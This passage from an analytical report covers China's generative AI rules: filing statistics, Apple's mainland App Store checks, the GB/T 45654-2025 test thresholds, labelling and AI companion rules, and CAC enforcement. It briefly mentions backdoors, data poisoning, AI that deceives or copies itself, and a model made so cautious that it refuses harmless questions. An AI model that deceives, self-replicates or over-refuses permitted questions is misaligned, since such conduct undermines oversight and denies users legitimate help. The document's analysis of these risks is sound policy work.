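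Registrations have grown much faster than new filings and outnumbered them by 520 to 497 in the first ten months of 2026. One likely reason is that more companies now build products on other firms' models than train their own. Another is the CAC's April campaign against unfiled services. Registrations nearly doubled in July and August and rose by another two-thirds over the next two months, which is consistent with many operators registering in response to the campaign.

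Beijing has the largest share of filings, but that share is shrinking. In January 2026 the city had about 30 percent of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that the city had 325 filed services by 28 October, which is about 26 percent of the national total.

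All these totals are cumulative, so they include any services that have since closed. They also can't be used to calculate a pass rate. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that about 45 percent had completed a filing. But Bit Wise points out that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public launch.

### App stores as gatekeepers

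App stores check for unfiled apps, so the CAC does not have to find every one itself. Yin and colleagues describe the stores as deputised to verify compliance before they list a service. Apple was slow to take on this kind of role. For years it let developers offer apps in China without the internet filings that local stores required, and it began checking for those filings in autumn 2023, after a new rule obliged app stores and developers to submit business details to regulators (The Star, *Apple enforces new check on apps in China as Beijing tightens oversight*, 2023).

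In November 2026 Apple began checking AI filings for apps on its mainland China store. Apple's *View China mainland compliance information* requires developers to declare whether each app on that store offers AI generation, such as a chatbot, an image generator or voice alteration. If it does, the developer must supply the number and registered name of an approved model or algorithm filing. Developers of new apps must provide this information when they submit the app, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Those with existing apps have until 31 January 2027. An app that fails the check can still go on sale in other countries, but Apple withholds it from the mainland store until the developer corrects the problem.

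The filing rules are most restrictive for apps built on another firm's technology. The developer must upload an authorisation that names the model or algorithm, its filing number and the developer's company. The authorising company's name must match the owner's name in the CAC's registry. A contract from a foreign AI company with no Chinese filing would therefore not be enough, nor would a filing number copied from a rival's product page.

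Apple also asks apps that distribute AI-generated content for proof of a security assessment from the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, which the Ministry of Public Security runs. This is separate from the assessment report in a model filing. A lawyer quoted by Bit Wise had already complained in 2024 that having more than one "security assessment" system was bound to confuse companies.

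Apple's check has gaps. It accepts either a model filing or an algorithm filing, so a developer could pass with only the easier of the two. It begins with the developer's own declaration, and it does not cover websites or models sold directly to business clients. Even so, it makes a small developer without a filing more likely to be caught. Regulators might take months to notice an unfiled app, or never notice it, whereas Apple can keep it off the store from the first day.

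### Whether filing amounts to a licence

Specialists quoted in Bit Wise disagree about how much power the filing system gives the state. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, says lawyers have observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that regulators made registration work more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. On Zhang's account, the state mainly keeps a record of what is on the market, but if Sheehan is right, it can stop a launch. A regulator that can stop a launch over political content could also do so over severe risks.

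The legal texts support Zhang's view. The CAC cannot create a licence through a departmental rule, and Article 17 mentions only filing, under provisions that originally let companies file after launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve model filing and lower the cost to companies.

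The procedure looks much more like licensing. A company gets its number only after two levels of government have reviewed the model. If it has no number, regulators may remove its product and Apple may exclude it from its store. The Guangzhou guide describes the provincial stage as *shenpi*, the usual Chinese word for administrative approval. A company can keep trying, but that helps little if it can't launch in the meantime.

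Sheehan's argument is more convincing for model filing. Zhang's description better fits application registration, which local offices handle and which requires no security assessment report. Some of the disagreement may come from people using "filing" for procedures that differ greatly in difficulty.

Model filing is in one respect harder on developers than a formal licence would be. China's Administrative Licensing Law gives applicants a deadline for the decision, written reasons for a refusal, and a right to challenge it. Because the CAC calls its procedure "filing", it can hold up a launch without clearly taking on those obligations. This gives it wide discretion to change its requirements, including by adding safety tests, without a new statute.

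The volume of filings may limit how closely officials examine each model. The 133 filings in September and October 2026 averaged three or four per working day. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling with the volume and was considering full review only for higher-risk models. The annual number of filings has risen since then, so the CAC must have added staff, simplified its review or left more of the work to provincial offices and contractors. A quick check might catch a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a highly capable model could behave dangerously over a long task.

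The CAC's control covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may respond to the filing requirement by focusing on business clients, or by launching overseas while they wait for a decision at home.

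## Running the tests in the generative AI security standard

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but gives no method for carrying one out. Companies take the method from GB/T 45654-2025, a technical standard that covers how to check training data, how many test questions to write, and what share of bad answers a model can give and still pass.

### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654-2025

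TC260 circulated a first draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect, and released the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The document was formally "technical documentation", which ranks below a national standard, but its general provisions directed providers to use its assessment methods when they filed a model and to submit the resulting report. SESEC, the office of a European standards expert posted to China, observed that the document gave the Article 17 assessment a clear standard.

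In May 2024 TC260 issued a draft national standard on the same subject and took comments until 22 July (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final text in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the final standard as largely a replica of TC260-003, with higher status but still not legally binding.

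In practice, the standard has become a condition of filing, because the company must submit a report on its assessment and officials need something to judge the report against. The introduction to SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) says the standard supports filing, registration and testing, and the scope clause describes it as a reference for regulators.

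In principle a company could use a different method. TC260-003 let a provider depart from a clause if it explained its own measures and proved they were equally effective. The 2025 text has no such provision, though it doesn't rule out making the same case. A company that tried would be asking officials to accept an unfamiliar test while its launch was on hold.

The parts of the standard also differ in force. The main body contains the 90 percent pass mark for a model's answers and the limit on bad material in a data source. The list of risks, the size of the question banks, the sample sizes and the refusal rates are in appendices marked "for reference". In 2024 the list of risks was formally part of the requirements, and the testing methods were in the main body. The tests therefore became less binding on paper, even though the document now has a higher rank. This probably makes little difference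 to a company that is filing, because the 90 percent rule relies on the appendices for its definition of a bad answer and its test method. In an introductory note, CSET's translators question how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

### The 31 risks and the question banks

A bad answer is one that contains any of 31 types of risk. The provider must build a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum for each type:

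| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Keywords per type | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
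| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

These minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute the rest. It must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

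Two more question banks test when the model refuses to answer. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the first two groups in the table. The other has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The second bank prevents a developer from passing by making its model decline anything that sounds political. The developer has to teach the model acceptable answers, which is harder than blocking the topic.

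### Checking the training data

The provider must sample each data source before collecting from it and sample the data again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first four groups in the table, the provider may not use the source. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset, so one bad website doesn't disqualify all the data a company has gathered from the web.

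The provider then filters all the data it has kept, and the filtered data must pass a stricter test. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data (text, images, audio and video) by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

Other rules concern where the data came from. A provider needs a suitable licence for open-source data, collection records for data it gathered itself, and authorisation records for anything its users typed in. It may not collect data from websites that prohibit crawling. If it buys data, it must have a valid contract and review the seller's evidence about source, quality and safety. For personal information, the standard follows Article 7 of the Interim Measures, but it normally requires separate consent when the information is sensitive.

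The data in each language and of each kind must come from more than one source. The provider may use foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the standard gives no ratio. Data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign here.

The standard also sets rules for the people who label data. A reviewer must approve every item labelled to make the model safer, while spot checks of each batch are enough for labels that teach the model ordinary tasks. Two companion standards, GB/T 45674 and GB/T 45652, cover labelling and training data in more detail.

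### A worked example

Imagine a company that is about to file a text chatbot and uses the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 |
| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
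| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 missed refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 needless refusals |

Suppose the company's reviewers find 97 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and the software finds 104 in a separate sample of 1,000. The model passes the first check at 90.3 percent but fails the second at 89.6 percent. Because it has to pass both, the company trains it to be more cautious and tests again. Now each check finds about 70 bad answers, and the model answers only 9 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it has also started refusing harmless questions about ethnic customs, and it fails because its 16 needless refusals are one over the limit.

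Ordinary users of a model that meets the 90 percent mark should see bad answers far less often than one time in ten. The mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any separate filter has removed the worst of them, and the company wrote the test questions to probe for the 31 risks.

But the pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while doing very badly on one of them. In a bank of the minimum size, 20 of the 2,000 questions might concern trade secrets, and a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 10 of those. The model could get all 10 wrong and still pass with up to 90 other failures. It could even fail every question on separatism, about 25 in the draw, and still pass. It might also pass the refusal test, where about 12 of the 300 questions would concern separatism and the limit is 15 missed refusals. Officials would very likely notice such a model when they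 tried it themselves, but they are less likely to notice one that leaks trade secrets.

The company also writes its own test questions, so it has an obvious reason to avoid the hardest ones. Officials can guard against this by reading the questions, which are part of the filing, and by asking their own.

### What a sample of 1,000 can miss

A sample of this size measures common failures well. If each answer is an independent draw, a model that gives bad answers 12 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of passing one of the 1,000-answer checks, and a model that gives them 8 percent of the time has about a 99 percent chance.

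The test is very poor at finding rare dangerous answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. The chance that 1,000 independent answers are all harmless is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so the test would miss the problem roughly nine times out of ten. The company would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If the same rate held in use, a service that answered a million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

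Even if testers found the dangerous answer, the model could still pass. The standard allows 100 failures, and it counts an answer that could get someone killed as one failure, the same as a mildly discriminatory remark.

A larger sample would help only if the questions could produce the failure. Some failures appear only when a user phrases a request in an unusual way or keeps pressing the model over a long conversation, and a bank of 2,000 standard questions may contain nothing similar. Testers usually look for such failures by deliberately attacking the model, which the standard does not require as a separate test. The standard does require providers to monitor user inputs for attacks and to fix safety problems that arise in service. These measures apply only after launch, but they may limit the damage from a rare failure.

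The standard also requires a provider to have a procedure for repeating its own assessment after an "important" update, but it doesn't define "important". The provider must have records of the new assessment, but the standard doesn't require it to send them to the CAC.

### What changed from 2024

Almost all of these numbers come from TC260-003, published in 2024. The pass marks and the minimum sizes of the keyword list and question banks are unchanged. The hand check of training data is stricter for models that handle several kinds of data, because TC260 had previously asked for 4,000 items in total. The question banks must now cover every language and type of content that the service offers. However, TC260-003 had separate keyword and classifier checks of the model's answers, with 1,000 questions each, and the new text merges them into one software check.

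The additions include regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. These devices must screen answers locally, keep safety logs and fetch new keyword lists when they connect to the internet.

The final standard drops three requirements from TC260-003. The earlier document required providers to build only on foundation models that had already been filed, not to train on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, and to assess the security of their chip and software supply. TC260 had added the last of these only after the October 2023 draft. Dropping the first probably changes little, because an app that calls an unfiled model still cannot use application registration.

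Providers once had to act when a user entered illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day, but now they set and announce their own limit. Labelling rules that cover all 31 risks were required and are now optional. The new text also drops a paragraph telling providers to watch for long-term dangers such as AI that deceives people or copies itself.

### Who writes the standard

The preface to GB/T 45654-2025 lists 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which all develop or sell their own models. The others are universities, research institutes and state bodies, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Two state bodies, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC (the national computer emergency response centre), head the list. The companies' share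 has grown from 49% in the 2024 document (17 of 35 organisations) to 56%, and neither list includes a consumer group.

The case for involving companies is that they know what is feasible. An official may not know how many answers a reviewer can grade reliably, or how often a classifier mistakes a history question for a political attack. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that for a different text, its voluntary risk framework, TC260 gathered views from across the AI community so that the framework would be practical and industry would accept it.

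The worry is that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. They have an incentive to prefer a pass mark that their models already meet, and the 90 percent mark stayed the same between 2024 and 2025 although models improved a great deal. Established companies may also welcome requirements that are harder for smaller competitors to meet. Baidu can easily maintain 10,000 keywords and update them every week, but a start-up with ten employees may struggle.

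The preface doesn't show who wrote which clause, so it cannot settle the argument over capture. The unchanged pass mark is fairly weak evidence of capture, since officials run their own tests and can hold up a filing whatever the company reports. Companies also seem unlikely to have asked for the rules on consent and data records. Capture would be a bigger problem where officials depend on companies to tell them what to test. A censor can judge an answer about Chinese history without help from Alibaba, but would probably need help to set a pass mark for a technical danger.

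### China's proposal for an international standard

China is also trying to shape the standards that other countries use. In September 2025 SAMR invited organisations to propose projects for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), according to SESEC's *China Launches Call for 2026 ISO Standard Projects* (2025). On 24 November 2026 SAMR announced that China and several other countries had jointly drafted a guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model "poisoning", the planting of harmful material in a model's training data. According to Xinhua, SAMR called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

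The project is older than the announcement suggests. The title in Xinhua's Chinese-language report matches that of ISO/IEC TS 25568, which a joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission is developing. China's original proposal form, SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), dates from April 2024, less than six weeks after TC260-003 came out. It named An Qing, an Alibaba employee, as the proposed project leader. The main drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 include someone with the same name, probably the same person, since Alibaba Cloud was a drafting organisation for that standard.

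The proposed guideline would help organisations identify risks, choose controls and decide who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. Unlike the domestic standard, the form mentions no pass marks and has no equivalent of the socialist values group. It also lists some risks that the domestic standard does not name, such as help with malware or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and over-reliance on AI.

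Members of the joint committee began voting on a draft on 8 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026). In its form, China had planned that stage for August 2025 and publication for January 2027, which now looks optimistic. The document would be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

China also has competition from Singapore, which put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8 in April 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Both countries can claim a first because China's project is about managing risk and Singapore's is about test methods, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

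## Meeting duties after launch and facing penalties

A provider can launch a service once it has a filing number, but its duties continue for as long as the service runs. Two newer sets of rules add detail to the general duties in the Interim Measures. Rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since 1 September 2025, and rules on AI companions since 15 July 2026. The CAC also regularly publishes notices about the accounts, apps and companies it has acted against, and these are the best guide to which duties it enforces.

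### Labels that users can see and labels they can't

The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling rules in March 2025 as the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Inside Privacy (2025), a law-firm blog, the measures implement labelling requirements already in the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. They added much more detail and gave platforms and app stores a role in checking.

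A visible label is text, sound or a graphic that users can easily notice. A service needs one if it offers any of the uses listed in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions. These are uses that could mislead the public, including chatbots that imitate a person, voice cloning, face swapping and realistic virtual scenes. For text and audio, the label can go at the start, in the middle, at the end or in the surrounding interface. An image needs a label in a suitable position, and a video needs one at its beginning and another around the player. If users can download or copy the output, the exported file must have a visible label too.

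A hidden label is an entry in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. It marks the content as synthetic and records the provider's name or code and a content number. Metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many programs drop it when they convert a file. Watermarks in the image or sound itself tend to survive better, but the measures encourage providers to use them without requiring it.

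A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format for labels. TC260 and SAMR finalised it alongside the measures, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The height of lettering on an image must be at least 5 percent of the image's shorter side, a video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds, and the audio signal is the Morse code for "AI". These core requirements are binding, so a provider can break the law with a label that is too small, but the sample designs are in non-binding appendices.

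Article 9 makes an exception for users who need content without a visible label, such as film editors. A provider may supply it if the user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it. The provider must then keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. Users who publish AI-generated content have to declare it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or offer tools for doing so.

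### Checks by platforms and app stores

Platforms that distribute content, such as video and social media apps, have to look for labels in what their users upload. The notice they add depends on how strong the evidence is:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show |
|---|---|
| Metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
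| No hidden label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform also adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata, which helps later platforms and anyone tracing the file. The last row is the hardest to apply. The measures set no accuracy target for detection software, and the duty to warn begins only when the platform detects something. A platform that misses a convincing fake with no metadata could argue that it has complied.

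App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check their labelling materials. Providers must also include these materials when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment. Regulators can therefore raise labelling problems before or after launch.

Open-weight models leave a gap in this system because a person who runs one at home can generate video without either kind of label, and the developer cannot add one afterwards. The user must still declare the video when publishing it, but enforcement depends on the user's honesty or the platform's detection software.

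### Rules for AI companions

The CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, because the text does not mention such providers.

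The exclusions are clear enough for a bank's help desk, but less clear for a general chatbot that answers factual questions and that some users also treat as a friend. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), criticise the measures for loose definitions and for leaving unclear which companies they regulate. Dong and Wang would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, which matters when one company runs the companion app and another supplies the model.

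Protection is strongest for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners, virtual family members or other simulated intimate relationships. Other companion services need a guardian's consent if the user is under 14. Providers must take steps to identify minors, for example by checking age, and move them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders that the companion isn't real. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

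For users of any age, a provider may not design a service to replace real social contact, control people psychologically or make them addicted. The measures also ban excessive flattery that leads to emotional dependence, and manipulation that pushes users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must display a reminder that AI is generating the conversation. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also show how long the user has been talking. The service must be easy to leave, and the companion may not keep talking to delay a user who has asked to stop.

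If a user expresses extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If the user expresses an intention to commit suicide, or faces another threat to life or a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to collect contact details at registration and detect crises in private conversations. They may miss a user who is in danger, or alert a family needlessly, for example because the user quoted a song lyric.

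The December 2025 draft went further, requiring a human to take over such conversations. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls the final duty softer and concludes that regulators dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Regulators also narrowed the scope, which originally covered emotional interaction with human-like AI more generally. But they strengthened child protection, adding the ban on virtual partners and the consent rule for under-14s in the final text.

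Developers also gained more freedom to use conversations as training data. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, the draft required separate consent before a company could train a model on interaction data or users' sensitive personal information. The final measures require separate consent only for sensitive personal information within those conversations, unless a law provides otherwise. People tell AI companions about their health and relationships, so much of what they say may still count as sensitive.

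### When a companion service needs a security assessment

A provider must assess its companion service and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these situations:

- before it launches the service, or adds companion features to an existing product;
- when new technology significantly changes the service;
- when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
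- when security risks could affect national security or the public interest;
- when the CAC requires it for another reason.

The report covers training data, the handling of crises, complaints, protection of minors and older people, and the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Provincial offices review the reports on paper once a year. If a provider has skipped an assessment, the CAC can set a deadline for a new one and may inspect the company's premises. App stores must also check that a companion app's assessment and any filing are complete before listing it.

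The size thresholds are easy to apply and focus attention on products that could affect many people. But a small service can still seriously harm an individual user, which is presumably why the rules also require an assessment before launch. Neither threshold depends on how capable the underlying model is.

In July 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew human-like bots, according to the headline of DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the measures influenced the decision. By autumn, new companion services were going through the ordinary filing system. The CAC's filing notice for September and October lists one newly filed service as a human-like interaction service.

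### Labelling cases from late 2025 to April 2026

On 25 November 2025, less than three months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC publicised its first large batch of labelling cases against apps. Some apps had not added visible labels to their output or to exported files, and others had left out hidden labels or put them in the wrong place. Distribution platforms in the group had not checked uploads for hidden labels or had not given users a way to declare AI content. Bird & Bird report that the CAC summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems by a deadline and removed apps from sale.

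Regulators also penalised users. In February 2026 they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode. The cases included invented stories, fabricated incidents and impersonation of public figures. By early May the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). That total may include the accounts penalised in February.

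The most prominent company in the record is ByteDance, which owns Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and develops the Doubao models. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng AI, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that the regulator found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI and labelling.

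Local cyberspace offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so the announcement doesn't show whether anyone paid a fine. It also mentions no suspension of the products. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) described the case as part of a stronger effort against misinformation.

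ByteDance could add the missing labels fairly cheaply, so the case is only a limited test of how far the CAC would go against a leading developer. It shows that the CAC will publicly name a major company's products over a technical breach. An order to withdraw a flagship model, or to delay one for months, would cost the company far more and would be better evidence of the CAC's resolve.

### The CAC's national campaigns

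The CAC runs much of its enforcement through campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which set priorities for local offices and platforms over several months. A 2025 campaign on AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant products by June of that year, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The 2026 campaign was much larger. The CAC reported its results in two notices, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) in July and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) in September:

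| | First phase, reported 6 July | Second phase, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak content review, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Products dealt with | More than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products | More than 2,400 websites, apps and other products |
| Accounts dealt with | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
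| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |

The first phase focused more on products, and the second more on people who post content. The CAC dealt with about 20 accounts for every website or app in the second phase, compared with fewer than two per product in the first. The first phase also led to the removal of nine open-source datasets and the withdrawal of more than 1,300 AI-related goods from sale.

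MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes the first-phase total as products removed, but the Chinese verb, *chuzhi*, means only that the authorities dealt with them. This could range from ordering a correction to closing the product, so the number removed from the market is probably lower. The total also counts individual AI agents, many of which users may have built in minutes on a larger platform.

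The July notice lists failure to file or register a model first among the campaign's targets. It gives no separate count of unfiled services and names none, but it describes local enforcement methods. Beijing's cyberspace office combined companies' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and tips from the public, and took down a batch of non-compliant apps. Guangdong used technical patrols, human review, site visits and summonses. Jiangsu opened its own complaints channel, and Zhejiang ordered improvements to models' content review, including frequent retesting.

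The content that regulators objected to in the September notice included fake disaster footage, invented videos of celebrities dancing or kissing, violent cartoons aimed at children, and crude AI remakes of classics such as *Journey to the West*. One group of cases concerned AI products themselves. Four platforms, whose names are partly hidden in the notice, hosted agents with pornographic profiles or dialogue, or content otherwise harmful to minors.

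These notices cite large developers mainly as examples of good behaviour. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC said that Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training material and output. Their inclusion in a campaign notice was therefore not a penalty.

The CAC continued enforcement after the second phase. On 6 November it reported removing another 47,000 items and dealing with 3,961 accounts for using AI to impersonate well-known people, in *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). Some accounts used cloned voices to sell goods, and others spread a false story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. The people they imitated may also have separate claims in court.

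### The range of sanctions

Regulators usually start with a summons, a formal meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong, and an order to correct the problem. The September notice reserves its list of heavier measures (a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure) for products whose operators refuse to correct them. The highest fine depends on which law the company has broken:

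| Legal source | Main sanctions | Highest fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Warning, public criticism and correction order, then suspension of the service | None of their own |
| Labelling measures | Whatever other laws and rules provide | None of their own |
| Human-like interaction measures | Warning, correction order, halt to new registrations, closure of the service | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm |
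| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Warning, correction order, closure of a website or app, loss of licences | 10 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Correction order, confiscation of illegal income, suspension of business | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover |

The human-like interaction measures can set fines because the agencies issued them as a departmental rule, Order No. 21. The labelling measures are a notice, which cannot create penalties. The fines for companion services match the limits that the State Council set in 2021 for fines that ministries create themselves, so the CAC and its partners set the highest fines they could without a statute.

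The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.49 million), according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The law allows fines only for breaches of its specific duties, such as the duty to stop the spread of banned content, and its new article on AI contains no specific duties.

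Even 10 million yuan is a small sum for a company like ByteDance. Removal from app stores is a much stronger threat, because it stops new users from joining and lets competitors take them. The CAC can also impose very large fines when data law applies, as in 2022, when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan over its handling of data. No fines appear in the 2026 notices on generative AI.

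Other authorities can also act, as Beijing's market regulator did in its first case over AI-forged celebrity images in advertising, according to the September and October 2025 issue of Bird & Bird's newsletter. Individuals can also face prosecution. In January 2026, an appeal court heard the first Chinese case in which an AI service provider had received a criminal sentence over pornographic content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

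### Which breaches bring penalties

Missing labels, impersonation, pornography, false information and harm to minors account for most of the published cases. These breaches are relatively easy to find because an inspector can see that a video has no label, or that an agent's profile picture is obscene, without knowing how the model works. Campaign targets also favour breaches that local offices can count, which may lead officials to pursue many small cases rather than a few difficult ones.

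Most of the penalties fall on account holders, and platforms carry out much of the enforcement. The notices repeatedly describe accounts as handled *yifa yiyue*, "according to law and agreement". "Agreement" refers to the platforms' terms of service, under which a company can close an account without a formal administrative penalty. This lets the CAC act on a huge scale with a limited staff, but it also makes the totals a poor measure of how often the CAC uses its own legal powers against developers.

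No published action penalises a leading developer over a severe risk such as help with a biological or cyber attack. The closest cases concern data poisoning. The July notice does mention cyberattacks, but it credits MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. It also praises DeepSeek for screening training data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model.

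The lack of such penalties is weak evidence that developers have these risks under control. The CAC chooses which cases to publish, and it could deal with a dangerous model through a private meeting or by delaying a filing. The labelling and companion rules also don't require tests for these dangers, so a developer could comply with both without checking for them. Still, the CAC has publicised action over cartoons, celebrity videos and remakes of old novels. If it had punished a major developer because its model helped with a cyberattack, it would have had good reason to publicise the case as a warning, unless it judged the details too sensitive.

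## Answering claims over false, defamatory or impersonating output

Regulators can order a company to correct a service or take it off the market, but a person whom the service has misled, defamed or imitated usually has to sue to get compensation. Unless a statute sets a special rule, the claim falls under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable for harm they cause through their own fault.

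### What a claimant has to prove

Under the first paragraph of Article 1165, a claimant must prove that the defendant infringed a legally protected right or interest, that the claimant suffered harm, that the infringement caused the harm, and that the defendant was at fault. AI providers rarely intend harm, so most arguments about fault concern negligence. The court asks whether the company met its duty of care by taking the precautions the court expects of a reasonable provider.

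Two other rules are easier on claimants. Under presumed fault, the defendant has to prove it was not at fault. Under strict liability, the claimant must show harm and causation but not fault. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that courts may apply either rule only where a statute provides for it. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a company's handling of personal data causes harm, and makers of defective products face strict liability. Someone suing over a chatbot's answer would therefore benefit if the court treated the chatbot as a product.

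### The invented campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court issued China's first judgment on an AI hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Neither side appealed, and the judgment was already final when the court announced it on 29 December 2025. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives a detailed account.

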